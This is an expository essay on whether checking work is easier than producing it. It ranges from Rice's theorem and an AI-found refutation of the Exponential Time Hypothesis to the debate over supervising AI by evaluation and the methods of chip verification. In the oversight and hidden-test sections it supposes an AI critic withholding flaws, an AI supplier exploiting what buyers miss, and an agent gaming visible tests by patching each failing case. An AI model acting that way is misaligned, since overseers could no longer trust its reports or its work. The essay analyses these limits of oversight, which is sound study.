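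In 1953, Henry Rice extended this to any property of a program's input and output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no checker can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind.

Addition is a simple example of how the proof works. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program adds two numbers correctly. To find out whether an unrelated program X halts, one could write a new program that runs X, discards the result, and then adds its two inputs. The new program adds correctly if and only if X halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

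The theorem rules out only a checker that is always right, always gives an answer and can take any program as input. A useful checker can give up one of these properties, for instance by answering "don't know" in difficult cases or by handling only programs of a simple form. Real computers have finite memory, which makes the question decidable in principle, but the number of possible states is so large that this rarely helps.

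### Certificates

The person who wrote a program usually knows why it works, and can pass that knowledge on as a certificate, which is evidence supplied with an answer to make its correctness quick to check. A certificate that a loop ends can be a whole-number quantity that starts positive and gets smaller on each round without going below zero. Anyone who confirms this knows that the loop must end. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of check, because the checker doesn't have to decide whether programs without a certificate are correct.

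Factoring shows how much work a certificate can save. Finding two primes that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes seconds. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, writes that when the primes have 1,000 digits each, checking their product takes a split second, while finding them from the product is practically impossible.

A SAT solver can also supply a certificate when a puzzle has no solution. It records each rule it learned, and a second, much simpler program checks that each rule follows from the earlier ones, down to the final contradiction. An engineer then needs to trust only the second program. Engineers also use such certificates for compilers and other tools. But if NP and co-NP are different classes, as most theorists believe, some pairs of equivalent circuits have no short certificate of any kind. A certificate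 also proves only the exact statement it accompanies.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

For nearly thirty years, most theorists assumed that hard cases of 3-SAT needed exponential time. Methods better than trying every setting had existed for decades. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes one from 1985 whose running time grows by a factor of about 1.62 with each extra switch, instead of 2. For 300 switches that cuts 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps to something like 5 × 10⁶², which is still hopeless. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that improvements of this kind must stop somewhere. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that there is some constant *c* greater than zero such that every method for solving 3-SAT with *n* switches needs, in the worst case, time

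2ᶜⁿ

The constant might be small, but no method could bring it down to zero.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI models had refuted the hypothesis. Fortnow gives the new bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out smaller factors, the running time is 2 to the power of

constant × *n* × (log log *n* ÷ √log *n*)

The fraction in brackets shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of *n*. Anthropic published its own refutation a day later. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), one of the company's internal models found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

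P versus NP remains open. P = NP would require a polynomial-time algorithm, and the new algorithm's running time still grows faster than any polynomial. The speedup also doesn't extend to all of NP. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. Many results showing that other problems were hard relied on ETH and have lost that support, although the problems may still be hard. Fortnow does not expect people or machines to settle P versus NP in his lifetime. His forecast deserves some caution, since he admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he failed to foresee AI finding proofs within five years.

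The refutation has not changed practical circuit checking. The fraction in the formula shrinks extremely slowly. Even with the constant set to 1 and logarithms to base two, it reaches one half only at 2²⁵⁶ switches, or about 10⁷⁷. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the version with the best bound does nothing more sophisticated than exhaustive search unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the rules), a number about 39,000 digits long. No computer could store such an input. Fortnow says that no version will ever beat CDCL in practice.

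Translating a circuit into 3-SAT normally adds a variable for every gate, and a circuit can have many more gates than inputs. A method whose running time is subexponential in the number of gates may therefore be no faster than trying every input.

OpenAI supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody had to read the argument to confirm that it was valid. People still had to check that the Lean statement expressed the intended result, and Szeider found that it does, with a slightly weaker bound. Understanding the proof took longer. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version completely unreadable, and that he and others prepared a clearer one before publication. People had this difficulty before AI too. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls checking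 every step of a difficult proof as a graduate student and then being unable to explain the idea behind it to his adviser.

### The case for easy evaluation

Most work that people might hand over to AI does not come with a proof. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jan Leike, who has led safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that people can still supervise it because evaluating work is easier than producing it. Their argument can be set out in four premises:

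1. AI systems will produce work that people could not produce themselves, or not nearly as quickly.
2. Judging a piece of work usually takes less skill and effort than producing it.
3. Where a person cannot judge the work alone, an AI critic can point out possible flaws, and confirming a flaw is easier than finding it.
4. Developers can use these judgments to train AI systems, by rewarding good work and penalising bad work.

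If all four hold, people can hand over tasks that they could not do themselves, including research on how to make AI safe.

Christiano supports the second premise with everyday experience. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and people can tell that a program is useful to them without knowing how to program. Leike defends the third in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He concedes that people are poor at finding all the bugs in a large body of code. But if a language model points to a suspicious line, a person can judge whether it really is a bug much more easily than they could have found it. This is the same advantage that a failing input gives to a chip engineer. (Some researchers would go further and have two AI systems debate the work in front of a human judge.)

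The third premise has a gap, however. A critic's report of a real flaw is evidence against the work, but a report of no flaws is weaker evidence that the work is sound, because the critic may have missed a flaw or withheld it. How much such a report is worth depends on how good and how honest the critic is.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, describes how the difficulty of checking relative to producing varies from task to task. Sudoku puzzles are slow to solve but trivial to check. Instagram took a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. For other tasks, checking is the slower step. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a scientific hypothesis that takes a minute to propose may take years to test. Preparation can make checking easier, for example when a teacher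 writes an answer key or a programmer writes a thorough set of tests.

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026) lists Wei's five conditions for easy checking: the task has an objectively right answer, a check takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the result ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them. If the law is right, AI will improve fastest at whatever people can measure, which will help less with tasks where the measurements miss something important.

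### Flaws that a buyer cannot see

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks that checking is not easier than producing for much of the work that matters. One of his examples is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm outside air into the house through gaps. The buyer feels a cold breeze at the front and concludes that the machine works well, because nothing prompts them to measure the temperature in the next room.

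Wentworth considers this typical. Buyers judge a product by the qualities they know how to check, and non-experts often don't know what else to ask. Someone who receives code from a contractor can see whether the app runs, but probably not whether it has security holes or will be hard to modify in two years. Wei's Instagram example has the same weakness, because a visitor clicking around the site would not notice that it stored passwords unsafely. An AI trained on human approval would learn to get the visible qualities right and would improve the others only by luck.

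Wentworth also argues that people who think about P versus NP get a misleading impression of how easy checking is, because the problems they study were chosen for having checkable answers. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no checker can decide whether an arbitrary program does. Christiano replies that this only shows that borderline cases are hard. It is easy to make a pile of sand at least six inches tall and very hard to judge whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, but the buyer can just ask for a taller one. Similarly, a buyer who can't tell whether a program halts can reject it and ask for one that more clearly does.

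This is a good answer when the supplier has clear cases to offer and no reason to deceive. It is weaker against a supplier, human or AI, that is looking for flaws the buyer will miss. To be safe, the buyer then has to rule out every possible trick, which is again a claim about all cases. The buyer could safely reject every doubtful design, but might then have none left to use.

Others reply that Wentworth's examples show only that checking is hard, whereas Christiano and Leike claim that it is easier than producing. A buyer who misses the fault in an air conditioner would probably not have designed a better one. This is a fair point about the second premise, but it gives less support to the conclusion. Handing over dangerous work requires checks that catch the serious flaws, and a check can miss them even if it is easier than producing the work.

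Whether checking becomes a bottleneck depends on how a person's checking time compares with the AI's writing time, not with the time a human would have needed to write the same work. By that measure, checking is often slower. A reviewer may need three hours for a paper that would have taken a person three months to write, but Monperrus, a software researcher, observes that AI can now generate a full paper in minutes, while each submission still takes up hours of a reviewer's time. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker".

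### Four tests of the argument

A finished Sudoku is the best case for Christiano and Leike's view that checking is easier than producing. A reader can confirm the answer by finding the digits 1 to 9 in each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. A magazine editor who buys new puzzles has a harder job, because a proper Sudoku must have only one solution. A second solution would immediately prove the puzzle faulty, but proving that none exists requires ruling out every other way of filling the grid. Software can do this for ordinary puzzles.

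Checking a processor takes roughly three times as many of a chip team's hours as designing it, so checking is much harder than writing the first draft of the RTL. It is still easier than producing a *correct* processor, which requires both. AI greatly reduces the work of drafting but leaves most of the checking to be done. An outside checker can also have a harder job than the designer, because the designer can keep to structures they understand well and the checker has to deal with whatever arrives. Hidden flaws of the kind Wentworth describes are common in processors too, and the first person to discover one may be a customer whose old programs depend on undocumented behaviour.

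Bridges are easier to check than processors in one important respect. A small change in load usually causes a small change in stress, so engineers can calculate a few severe cases and have some confidence about the milder ones. A second engineer can repeat those calculations without going through the alternatives the designer considered. But the checks cover only the kinds of failure that engineers know about. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a moderate wind. Its designers allowed for steady wind pressure, but not for the twisting motion that destroyed the deck. The buyers were experts and still did not know to ask about twisting, as Wentworth would predict. Engineers have since made wind-tunnel tests a normal part of designing long bridges, so the same flaw is now fairly easy to find.

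A company strategy meets almost none of Wei's conditions. The results take years to arrive, they depend on competitors and luck, and the firm never learns how another strategy would have done. Directors can check parts of a strategy. An AI critic might show them that the plan double-counts revenue or relies on a shrinking market, and they could confirm either within an hour. They may also be better at choosing between two plans than at writing one. But a plan can pass every such check and still be bad, and an AI can write 50 plausible plans in the time the board needs to discuss one.

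## What a passed test shows

A design that passes all its tests may still be faulty, because the tests cover only a tiny share of the possible cases. How strongly a pass suggests that the design is correct depends on which cases the tests covered and whether anyone would have noticed a wrong answer. When AI generates many designs, it also depends on how many others were put through the same test.

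### Constrained-random simulation

Chip teams do most of their testing with random inputs steered towards interesting cases. Ibex, a small open-source processor, is a useful example because its developers publish their methods. It runs RISC-V, an instruction set with no licence fee. Suppose the team wants to test Ibex's division instruction.

A generator first writes random programs that obey a set of constraints, for example that every loop must end. *Constraint-Based Random Stimuli Generation for Hardware Verification* (Naveh, Rimon and colleagues, 2007) reports that IBM used such a generator for many of its PowerPC processors and for the one in Microsoft's Xbox. The testbench, the software that surrounds the simulated chip, then adds disturbances. Ibex's *Verification Overview* lists random memory delays, memory errors, interrupts and debug requests. These can expose faults that appear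 only when, for example, an interrupt arrives during a slow division.

The simulated processor runs each program alongside a reference model. Ibex's reference model is Spike, a program that computes what each RISC-V instruction should do. The testbench passes every interrupt and memory error to Spike, since otherwise the two would diverge even without a bug.

The testbench then compares the two. According to Ibex's documentation, it checks the result of every instruction and every memory access, and any mismatch fails the test. Synopsys (2025), which sells tools for this, points out that such a comparison reports a bug immediately instead of at the end of the simulation. It can also catch bugs that a comparison at the end would miss, because a program may overwrite a wrong value before it finishes.

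After many test programs have run, a coverage report lists what they reached. It might show that no program divided by zero. RISC-V specifies the result of dividing by zero, but a random 32-bit divisor is zero only about once in 4.3 billion times. An engineer therefore constrains the generator to make one divisor in 20 zero, and it writes new programs. *Coverage Driven Distribution* describes a way for the simulator to adjust its random choices to fill such gaps, and reports that coverage rose faster than with ordinary constrained-random tests.

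Passing a single random run proves little, because the result can depend on the seed, a number that determines all the run's random choices. Ibex's *Verification Stages* records that one test, which combines many kinds of disturbance, passes with some seeds and fails with many others, so a team that tried only one seed could have recorded a pass. Ibex also has far too many configurations to verify them all, so its developers concentrate on a few, and their results hold only for those.

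### Code coverage and functional coverage

Code coverage measures how much of the RTL the tests have executed, such as the share of its lines or branches, and the simulator can calculate this automatically. Functional coverage measures how many situations, such as "division by zero", the tests have produced from a list that engineers have to write.

A bug can survive 100% of both. Suppose a circuit adds two brightness values between 0 and 255, and the specification says that any sum above 255 should come out as 255. The designer writes:

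1. Let *s* = *a* + *b*.
2. If *s* > 256, output 255.
3. Otherwise, output the last eight binary digits of *s*.

The 256 should be 255. When the sum is exactly 256, its last eight binary digits are all zero, so a pixel that should be white turns black.

The tests 10 + 20 and 200 + 100 both give the right answer. Together they execute every line and both branches, so code coverage is 100%. Functional coverage is also 100% if the functional list has two entries, "sum in range" and "sum out of range". An engineer who added "sum exactly 256" to the list would see that neither test covers it, but would first have to suspect a problem at the boundary.

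Random tests would find this bug fairly quickly, because 255 of the 65,536 possible pairs add up to 256. In a 32-bit version of the circuit, only about one pair in 4.3 billion adds up to the equivalent value, 2^32.

Code coverage can't reveal missing code either. If a designer forgets to implement an instruction, there are no lines for the tests to miss. A functional list helps here if engineers draw it up from the specification instead of from the RTL. *Formal verification of low-power RISC-V processors* reports finding instructions that a processor failed to carry out, as well as bugs in processors that had already been through verification and tape-out. (The work comes from Axiomise, which sells formal verification.)

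Low coverage is therefore a clear sign of inadequate testing, but high coverage is only weak evidence that testing is adequate. Ibex's developers report more than 90% code and functional coverage and still describe verification as "not yet closed". For very simple logic, code coverage may be enough. OpenTitan's *Ibex RISC-V Core Wrapper DV document*, from a project that builds a chip around Ibex, omits functional coverage for a few simple features that the chip-level tests already check.

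### Mutation testing

Coverage shows that the tests ran a piece of the design, but not that they would detect a mistake in it. Mutation testing measures this directly by making many copies of the design, each with one small deliberate change, and running the tests on every copy. The tests "kill" a changed copy, or mutant, if at least one test fails on it.

Here are five mutants of the corrected brightness circuit, which uses 255 in line 2:

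| Change | 10 + 20 | 200 + 100 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| + becomes − | wrong | wrong | killed |
| > becomes < | wrong | wrong | killed |
| "output 255" becomes "output 254" | right | wrong | killed |
| "> 255" becomes "> 256" | right | right | survives |
| "> 255" becomes "≥ 255" | right | right | survives |

The fourth mutant is the original bug. Its survival shows that no test covers the boundary, and adding a test of 128 + 128 kills it. No test can kill the fifth, because a sum of exactly 255 gives 255 whichever branch handles it. Someone has to recognise such harmless mutants and set them aside, which can be difficult because there is no easy way in general to decide whether two circuits are equivalent.

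Mutation testing also checks the comparison with the reference model. If someone accidentally switched that comparison off, coverage would stay at 100%, but almost every mutant would survive.

Mutation testing takes a lot of computation, because a thousand mutants can require a thousand runs of the tests. It also imitates slips better than misunderstandings, because a mutant is a small change to existing code. The fact that tests catch mutants is therefore little evidence that they would catch a feature the designer left out or a specification the designer misread.

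### The rule of three

Engineers often want a number for how reliable a design is once it has passed its tests. If a design fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* independent random tests is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance of passing all *n* tests falls to 5% when the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For example, after 3,000 tests without a failure, it is below about one in 1,000. The 95% means that a design with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

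In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

The rule holds only if the test inputs have the same distribution as the inputs in use, the tests are independent, and someone notices every failure. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, shows how easily the first condition can fail. Some safety software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. A supplier may have records of years of operation in which that combination never occurred. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the software will fail repeatedly, even though the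 new inputs otherwise match the old ones.

In another of Ladkin's cases, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

Tests of a system with memory are hard to treat as independent, because a processor's behaviour can depend on everything since it was last reset. Ladkin therefore counts the whole sequence of inputs between one reset and the next as a single input, so a program of a billion instructions is one test. Ladkin considers this method nearly infeasible for a real-time operating system, because a long sequence of inputs will probably never occur twice.

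Constrained-random simulation deliberately breaks the condition about inputs by testing rare cases far more often than they occur in use. A test might divide by zero one time in 20, for example, which no customer's software does. This finds bugs sooner, but a pass no longer gives a failure rate in use. Motorola's 40 billion random cycles without a bug therefore do not show that its customers would encounter fewer than one bug in 13 billion cycles.

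### Failure rates too low to measure

Even when every condition holds, testing can't verify some reliability targets in a practical amount of time. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Suppose an aircraft's control computer is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure must then be about 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

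One possible shortcut is to record how the failure rate drops as engineers fix bugs, and assume the trend will continue. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the rate dropped from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six bugs. If the fitted trend held, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Another approach is redundancy, in which three teams write the program separately and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together on only about three inputs in 10¹². But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Measuring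 the rate of shared failures directly would take as long as testing the whole system.

Testing faster than real time can work for slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a testing time of 16 days. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so the same approach doesn't shorten their testing. Simulating a large processor that exists only as RTL can be millions of times slower than running the finished chip.

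Such systems may be reliable enough, but no practical amount of testing can show this before they are used. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. Evidence may come after release, because a million computers in use for a year accumulate about nine billion hours of operation, but customers are then the ones who encounter any failures.

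Engineers who want more confidence before release have to use what they know about how the design works inside. Butler and Finelli treat the choice between formal verification and redundancy as a matter of reasoning also, because no experiment can show which works better at very low failure rates.

Many products have easier targets. If a maker can accept one failure in 10,000 hours, it can run 1,000 copies for 30 hours each. Having no failures is enough if the tests resemble real use, but the maker needs 1,000 working copies to run them.

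### A processor in 12 hours

AI agents that design chips also test them as they go. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an agent built by their startup, Verkor. In a 219-word document, they asked it for a simple RISC-V processor with a 1.6 GHz clock and the highest possible score on CoreMark, a benchmark for small processors. Twelve hours later it had produced a complete layout for a processor called VerCore, which reached 1.48 GHz in timing analysis.

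The agent wrote tests for each module and fixed the module until they passed. It then ran whole programs on the simulated processor and compared its register contents and memory accesses with Spike's. The programs included CoreMark itself and MD5, which computes a short fingerprint of a file.

This comparison caught at least one serious bug. A pipelined processor fetches the next instructions before it finishes the current one, so it must discard them when the program jumps elsewhere. VerCore executed an instruction it should have discarded, so the third value it wrote to a register differed from Spike's. The agent traced the mismatch to its cause.

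MD5 is a fairly demanding test because an error in almost any step changes the fingerprint. But ordinary programs rarely trigger unusual cases, and CoreMark was the program the agent had to optimise for. Krishna and colleagues report no coverage figure and mention no randomly generated programs. Ibex's developers use the same reference model but also test with random programs, interrupts and memory errors.

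Conventional simulation can also miss bugs in processors of this type. SemiWiki (2025) reports that the verification firm LUBIS EDA found several in another pipelined RISC-V processor, some on the first day. This is a vendor's account of its own success, but it is consistent with what Axiomise found. VerCore's results support the claim that it can run ordinary programs, but they are far from enough to justify paying for a mask set.

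Nobody had manufactured VerCore when the trade press covered it in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* reports that the layout uses an academic model of a 7 nm process, not one a factory runs, and that Verkor expects a production chip to need five to ten human experts. Kundu's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* reports that Verkor planned to show an FPGA version at a conference in July 2026. An FPGA version can run much longer programs than a simulation can, but it can't show whether VerCore's layout would work.

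### An accelerator in 80 hours

In May 2026 Verkor described a second version of the agent and four of its designs. The largest, VerTQ, is an accelerator for running language models. It compresses the data a model stores about the text so far to less than a quarter of its size, and does part of the model's arithmetic on the compressed data. The agent designed VerTQ in 80 hours, starting from about a page of instructions, published descriptions of the compression method and an existing software version.

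Krishna and colleagues report that the agent tested each module against Python programs, and the whole design against data from Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Because they had few simulation servers, the test of the whole design used a context of only 64 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. They suggest that an emulator or a server farm might allow a test with 32,000 tokens, 500 times as many. A design with a counter that overflowed after 1,000 tokens would have passed the 64-token test.

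The comparison was also less clear-cut than VerCore's. The agent used less precise arithmetic in parts of VerTQ to save space, so correct hardware gave slightly different answers from the Python version. The agent had to trace every discrepancy to its cause. Most were acceptable rounding, but one came from a real bug in a unit that computes exponentials. A tester who allowed a generous margin of error might have accepted that bug, but a very strict margin would have failed a sound design.

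VerTQ exists as a layout for an FPGA, and its size as a custom chip is an estimate. Under the instructions, connecting it to a real FPGA would come later. Krishna and colleagues report no manufactured chip or test on a physical device for any of the four designs. They call human review the major bottleneck in using the agent, and the only remedy they have found is for human designers to think through the main constraints beforehand.

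### What 918,000 additions support

The smallest of the four designs adds and subtracts 32-bit floating-point numbers. The agent spent most of its effort on testing it, and produced 918,000 test cases, some random and some chosen as awkward. These cover at most this share of the 2⁶⁴ possible pairs:

918,000 ÷ 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁴

The finished unit can do 896 million additions a second, so it would get through the whole test set in about a millisecond.

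The 918,000 passes are weak evidence of reliability. Even if all the cases had been independent and representative of actual use, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in 306,000 on the failure rate. A unit failing at that rate would still produce about 2,900 wrong answers a second at full speed.

They are better evidence that the adder has no common fault, although the share of inputs covered is a poor guide to how much better. The agent also designed an AES encryption circuit, which it tested on official examples and about 100,000 random inputs. For any one key there are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, so the random tests cover about 3 × 10⁻³⁴ of them, a far smaller share than for the adder. But the circuit's data path consists largely of 160 copies of a table with 256 entries, and each encryption looks up one entry in every copy. The random inputs therefore reach each entry about 390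 times on average, and a single wrong entry would change the output, so the tests are enough to check all the tables despite covering a tiny share of the inputs.

Floating-point addition is less forgiving. The computer stores each number as a sign, an exponent that gives its rough size, and a fraction with the remaining digits. If every bit is random, then in about four pairs out of five one number is so much larger that the other doesn't affect the sum. One of the difficult cases occurs when two numbers nearly cancel. The chance that two random numbers have opposite signs, the same exponent and the same first 20 binary digits in their fractions is:

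½ × 1/256 × 1/2²⁰ ≈ 1 in 540 million

A set of 918,000 random pairs would probably contain no such case, which is why the agent also needed awkward cases chosen deliberately.

The tests therefore make it very unlikely that the adder has a fault affecting, say, one random input in 10,000. They also rule out errors in the awkward cases that the agent tried. The adder could still have a fault confined to a small region of inputs that neither kind of test reached. The adder and the reference model could also share a mistake, because the agent wrote both, though it built the model on a widely used Python library.

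### Many designs and one imperfect check

False acceptance means that a faulty design passes a check. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 1% of faulty designs. This is a good check for a firm that tests one design a year. If an AI agent submits 100 faulty designs, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 500 faulty designs the chance is over 99%.

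The probability that a passed design is sound also depends on the proportion of sound designs among those checked. The table shows the results of applying the same check to 10,000 hypothetical designs, assuming that it accepts every sound one.

| Sound designs submitted | Faulty designs submitted | Faulty designs that pass | Share of passes that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
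| 1,000 | 9,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 99 | 50% |
| 10 | 9,990 | 100 | 91% |

If only one design in 100 is sound, about half of the designs that pass are faulty, even when the check catches 99% of faulty designs. A firm that had used the check on careful human work and then applied it to large numbers of cheap AI designs could therefore find that a much larger share of its passed designs were faulty, even though the check hadn't changed.

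The same arithmetic applies to one agent that keeps changing a design until it passes the tests. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being sound, the first attempt to pass will be faulty about half the time. An agent that traces each failure to its cause, as Verkor's agent did with the jump bug, should do better than one that makes random changes, because its later attempts are more likely to be sound.

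A firm with more candidate designs can compensate by running more tests on each, and the number needed grows slowly. To have 95% confidence that no design above a given failure rate gets through, a firm with 100 candidates needs only about 2.5 times as many random tests per design as a firm with one. With a million candidates, it needs 5.6 times as many. But more tests help only with faults that the tests can trigger and that comparison with the reference model can detect, so they won't reveal a mistake that the model shares with the design.

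A second check would help more if it were independent of the first. In the third row of the table, an independent check with 1% false acceptance would let through only about one of the 99 remaining faulty designs. Running the same tests again would catch none of them. In practice, faults that escape one check are often hard for the next one to catch too. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs written by different programmers failed on the same inputs.

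### Hidden tests

The 63% figure rests on the assumption that faulty designs pass by luck, but a designer who can see the tests can fit a design to them. At the extreme, a circuit could store the answers to all 918,000 additions in a table. It would pass every test but couldn't do any other addition. Milder versions are more likely, such as when a person or an AI agent patches each failing case separately without fixing the underlying fault.

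A tester can hold back some tests to catch a design that only stores the answers to tests its designer has seen. A table of stored sums would fail almost immediately on new additions, while a real adder would pass.

Hidden tests become less informative with use, because the designer learns something about them from each result. A student who can retake an exam of 100 yes-or-no questions as often as they like, and is told only the total mark, can change one answer at a time and check whether the mark rises or falls. After about 100 attempts they can get full marks without understanding any of the questions. A tester who reveals the failing inputs gives away even more, because the designer can then patch the design for each one. When the design later passes those tests, the pass is no longer evidence about inputs the designer hasn't seen.

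Hidden tests stay useful for much longer if the tester reports only "pass" or "fail". Suppose there are 1,000 hidden tests, drawn at random from real use. If the designer submits one design and it passes, its failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the designer may submit up to 100 designs and stops at the first pass, the limit rises to 0.76%, and with up to a million it is only 1.7%. However, the tester has to count the failed submissions to calculate this limit, and a bare "fail" gives an honest designer very little help in finding the bug.

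Constrained-random simulation can avoid this dilemma because each new seed produces a fresh set of tests. The team can reveal every failure and use different tests next time, though this takes more computing. New seeds can't produce cases that the constraints rule out. Some good tests are also hard to replace, such as recordings of customers' software or awkward cases that took an expert weeks to devise. It makes sense to save those until a design has passed everything else.

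## Restricting designs so that they can be checked

Christiano's answer to the halting problem was that a buyer can reject any program whose behaviour is hard to determine and ask for a clearer one. Chip engineers have similarly, for decades, ruled out large families of designs, including many that would work, because the remaining designs are far easier to check.

### Layout rules

In the mid-1970s every chip factory had its own book of layout rules, often 40 pages or longer, and designers used odd angles and curves to squeeze shapes together. The computer architect Lynn Conway was then working with Carver Mead of Caltech on simpler ways to design chips. In *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution* (2012), Conway recalls that layout was the step they struggled to simplify, and that it was unclear how a program could check much denser chips against such complicated rules.

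In 1977 Conway replaced the lengths in the rules with ratios. The designer takes the largest of the factory's minimum widths, gaps and overlaps, and calls half of it λ (lambda). Every rule is then a multiple of λ. Metal wires, for example, must be at least 3λ wide and 3λ apart, while 2λ is enough on the layers that form the transistors. Wires run only at right angles, on a grid. The first version, which Conway called "crude and non-optimal", fitted on one page, and the final version took two.

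*CMOS Layout* (2002), a lecture from an MIT course, explains how a program checks such rules. The program reduces the layout to a list of edges, labels each edge with its wire, and measures the distance from the ends of each edge to the neighbouring edges. If two edges of the same wire are too close, the wire is too narrow, and if edges of different wires are too close, the gap is too small. Each measurement involves only nearby shapes, so a layout twice as large takes roughly twice the work, whereas doubling the number of digits in an adder squares the number of input pairs.

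Designs take up more area when the rules are written in terms of λ. In the lecture's example, λ is 0.5 micrometres, and neighbouring metal wires with contacts must be 8λ, or 4 micrometres, apart from centre to centre. Rules written directly in micrometres allow 2.75. Twenty such wires therefore take up 80 micrometres under the λ rules instead of 55.

Most commercial firms would not give up that much chip area for simpler rules. According to the teaching site *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*, λ rules now play essentially no role in commercial chips, and factories publish their rules in absolute units. The number of rules has grown from a few hundred at 60 nm to thousands at 7 nm, according to software vendors cited in *Design Rule Checking with a CNN Based Feature Extractor* (2020). Chip firms recovered the space by accepting many more restrictions, but a program can still check designs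 against them.

But someone has to write that program. *Rule2DRC* (Kim, Byun et al., 2026) describes translating written rules into checking scripts as a major bottleneck that returns with every new manufacturing process. The paper introduces a set of 1,000 rules and 13,921 small layouts for testing AI agents on this job. Where feasible, some layouts break a rule by the smallest possible margin, because a script with a slightly wrong limit would pass easier tests.

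Once the scripts exist, checking a layout is far easier than repairing it. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues report that one full check took between 10 seconds and 3 hours and required no human judgment. The best AI agent removed every violation in 95% of its attempts on artificial cases, but in only 55% of its attempts on violations left over from real design runs. Passing the check shows only that the layout follows the rules. Deleting an offending wire would satisfy them, so engineers still need to separately compare the drawn circuit with the intended gates.

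### A common clock

In a circuit without a clock, each part reacts as soon as a signal reaches it, so the result can depend on which signal arrives first. Ten signals can arrive in about 3.6 million orders, and the order may change with temperature or from one copy of the chip to the next.

Synchronous design requires all registers to share one clock and every loop in the circuit to pass through a register. The order in which signals arrive between clock ticks then doesn't matter, as long as they all settle before the next tick. Engineers can therefore check what the circuit computes separately from its delays.

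The second check is static timing analysis, which engineers run after layout. For each gate, the software takes the latest arrival time among the gate's inputs and adds the gate's delay. Suppose each cell of a 64-digit ripple-carry adder takes 10 picoseconds to pass on its carry. The last carry is ready after 640 picoseconds, which is soon enough for a 1 GHz clock (1,000 picoseconds between ticks) but too late for a 2 GHz clock (500). The calculation takes 64 additions and holds for all 2¹²⁸ pairs of inputs. A similar calculation with the earliest arrival times checks that no new value arrives early enough to corrupt the one a register is still storing.

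Timing analysis also shows designers where to make repairs. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026), Ding, Zou and colleagues describe an AI agent working on a circuit that discards duplicate boxes around objects in an image. Two boxes with areas *a* and *b* count as duplicates if their overlap *i* is more than half of the area they cover together:

*a* + *b* − *i* < 2*i*

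The slowest path ran through this comparison and took 3.60 nanoseconds, against a target of 3.33. The agent rewrote the condition as *a* + *b* < 3*i*, which needs no subtraction, and this reduced the delay to 3.31 nanoseconds. Timing software can confirm that the new path is fast enough, but not that the new condition is equivalent to the original.

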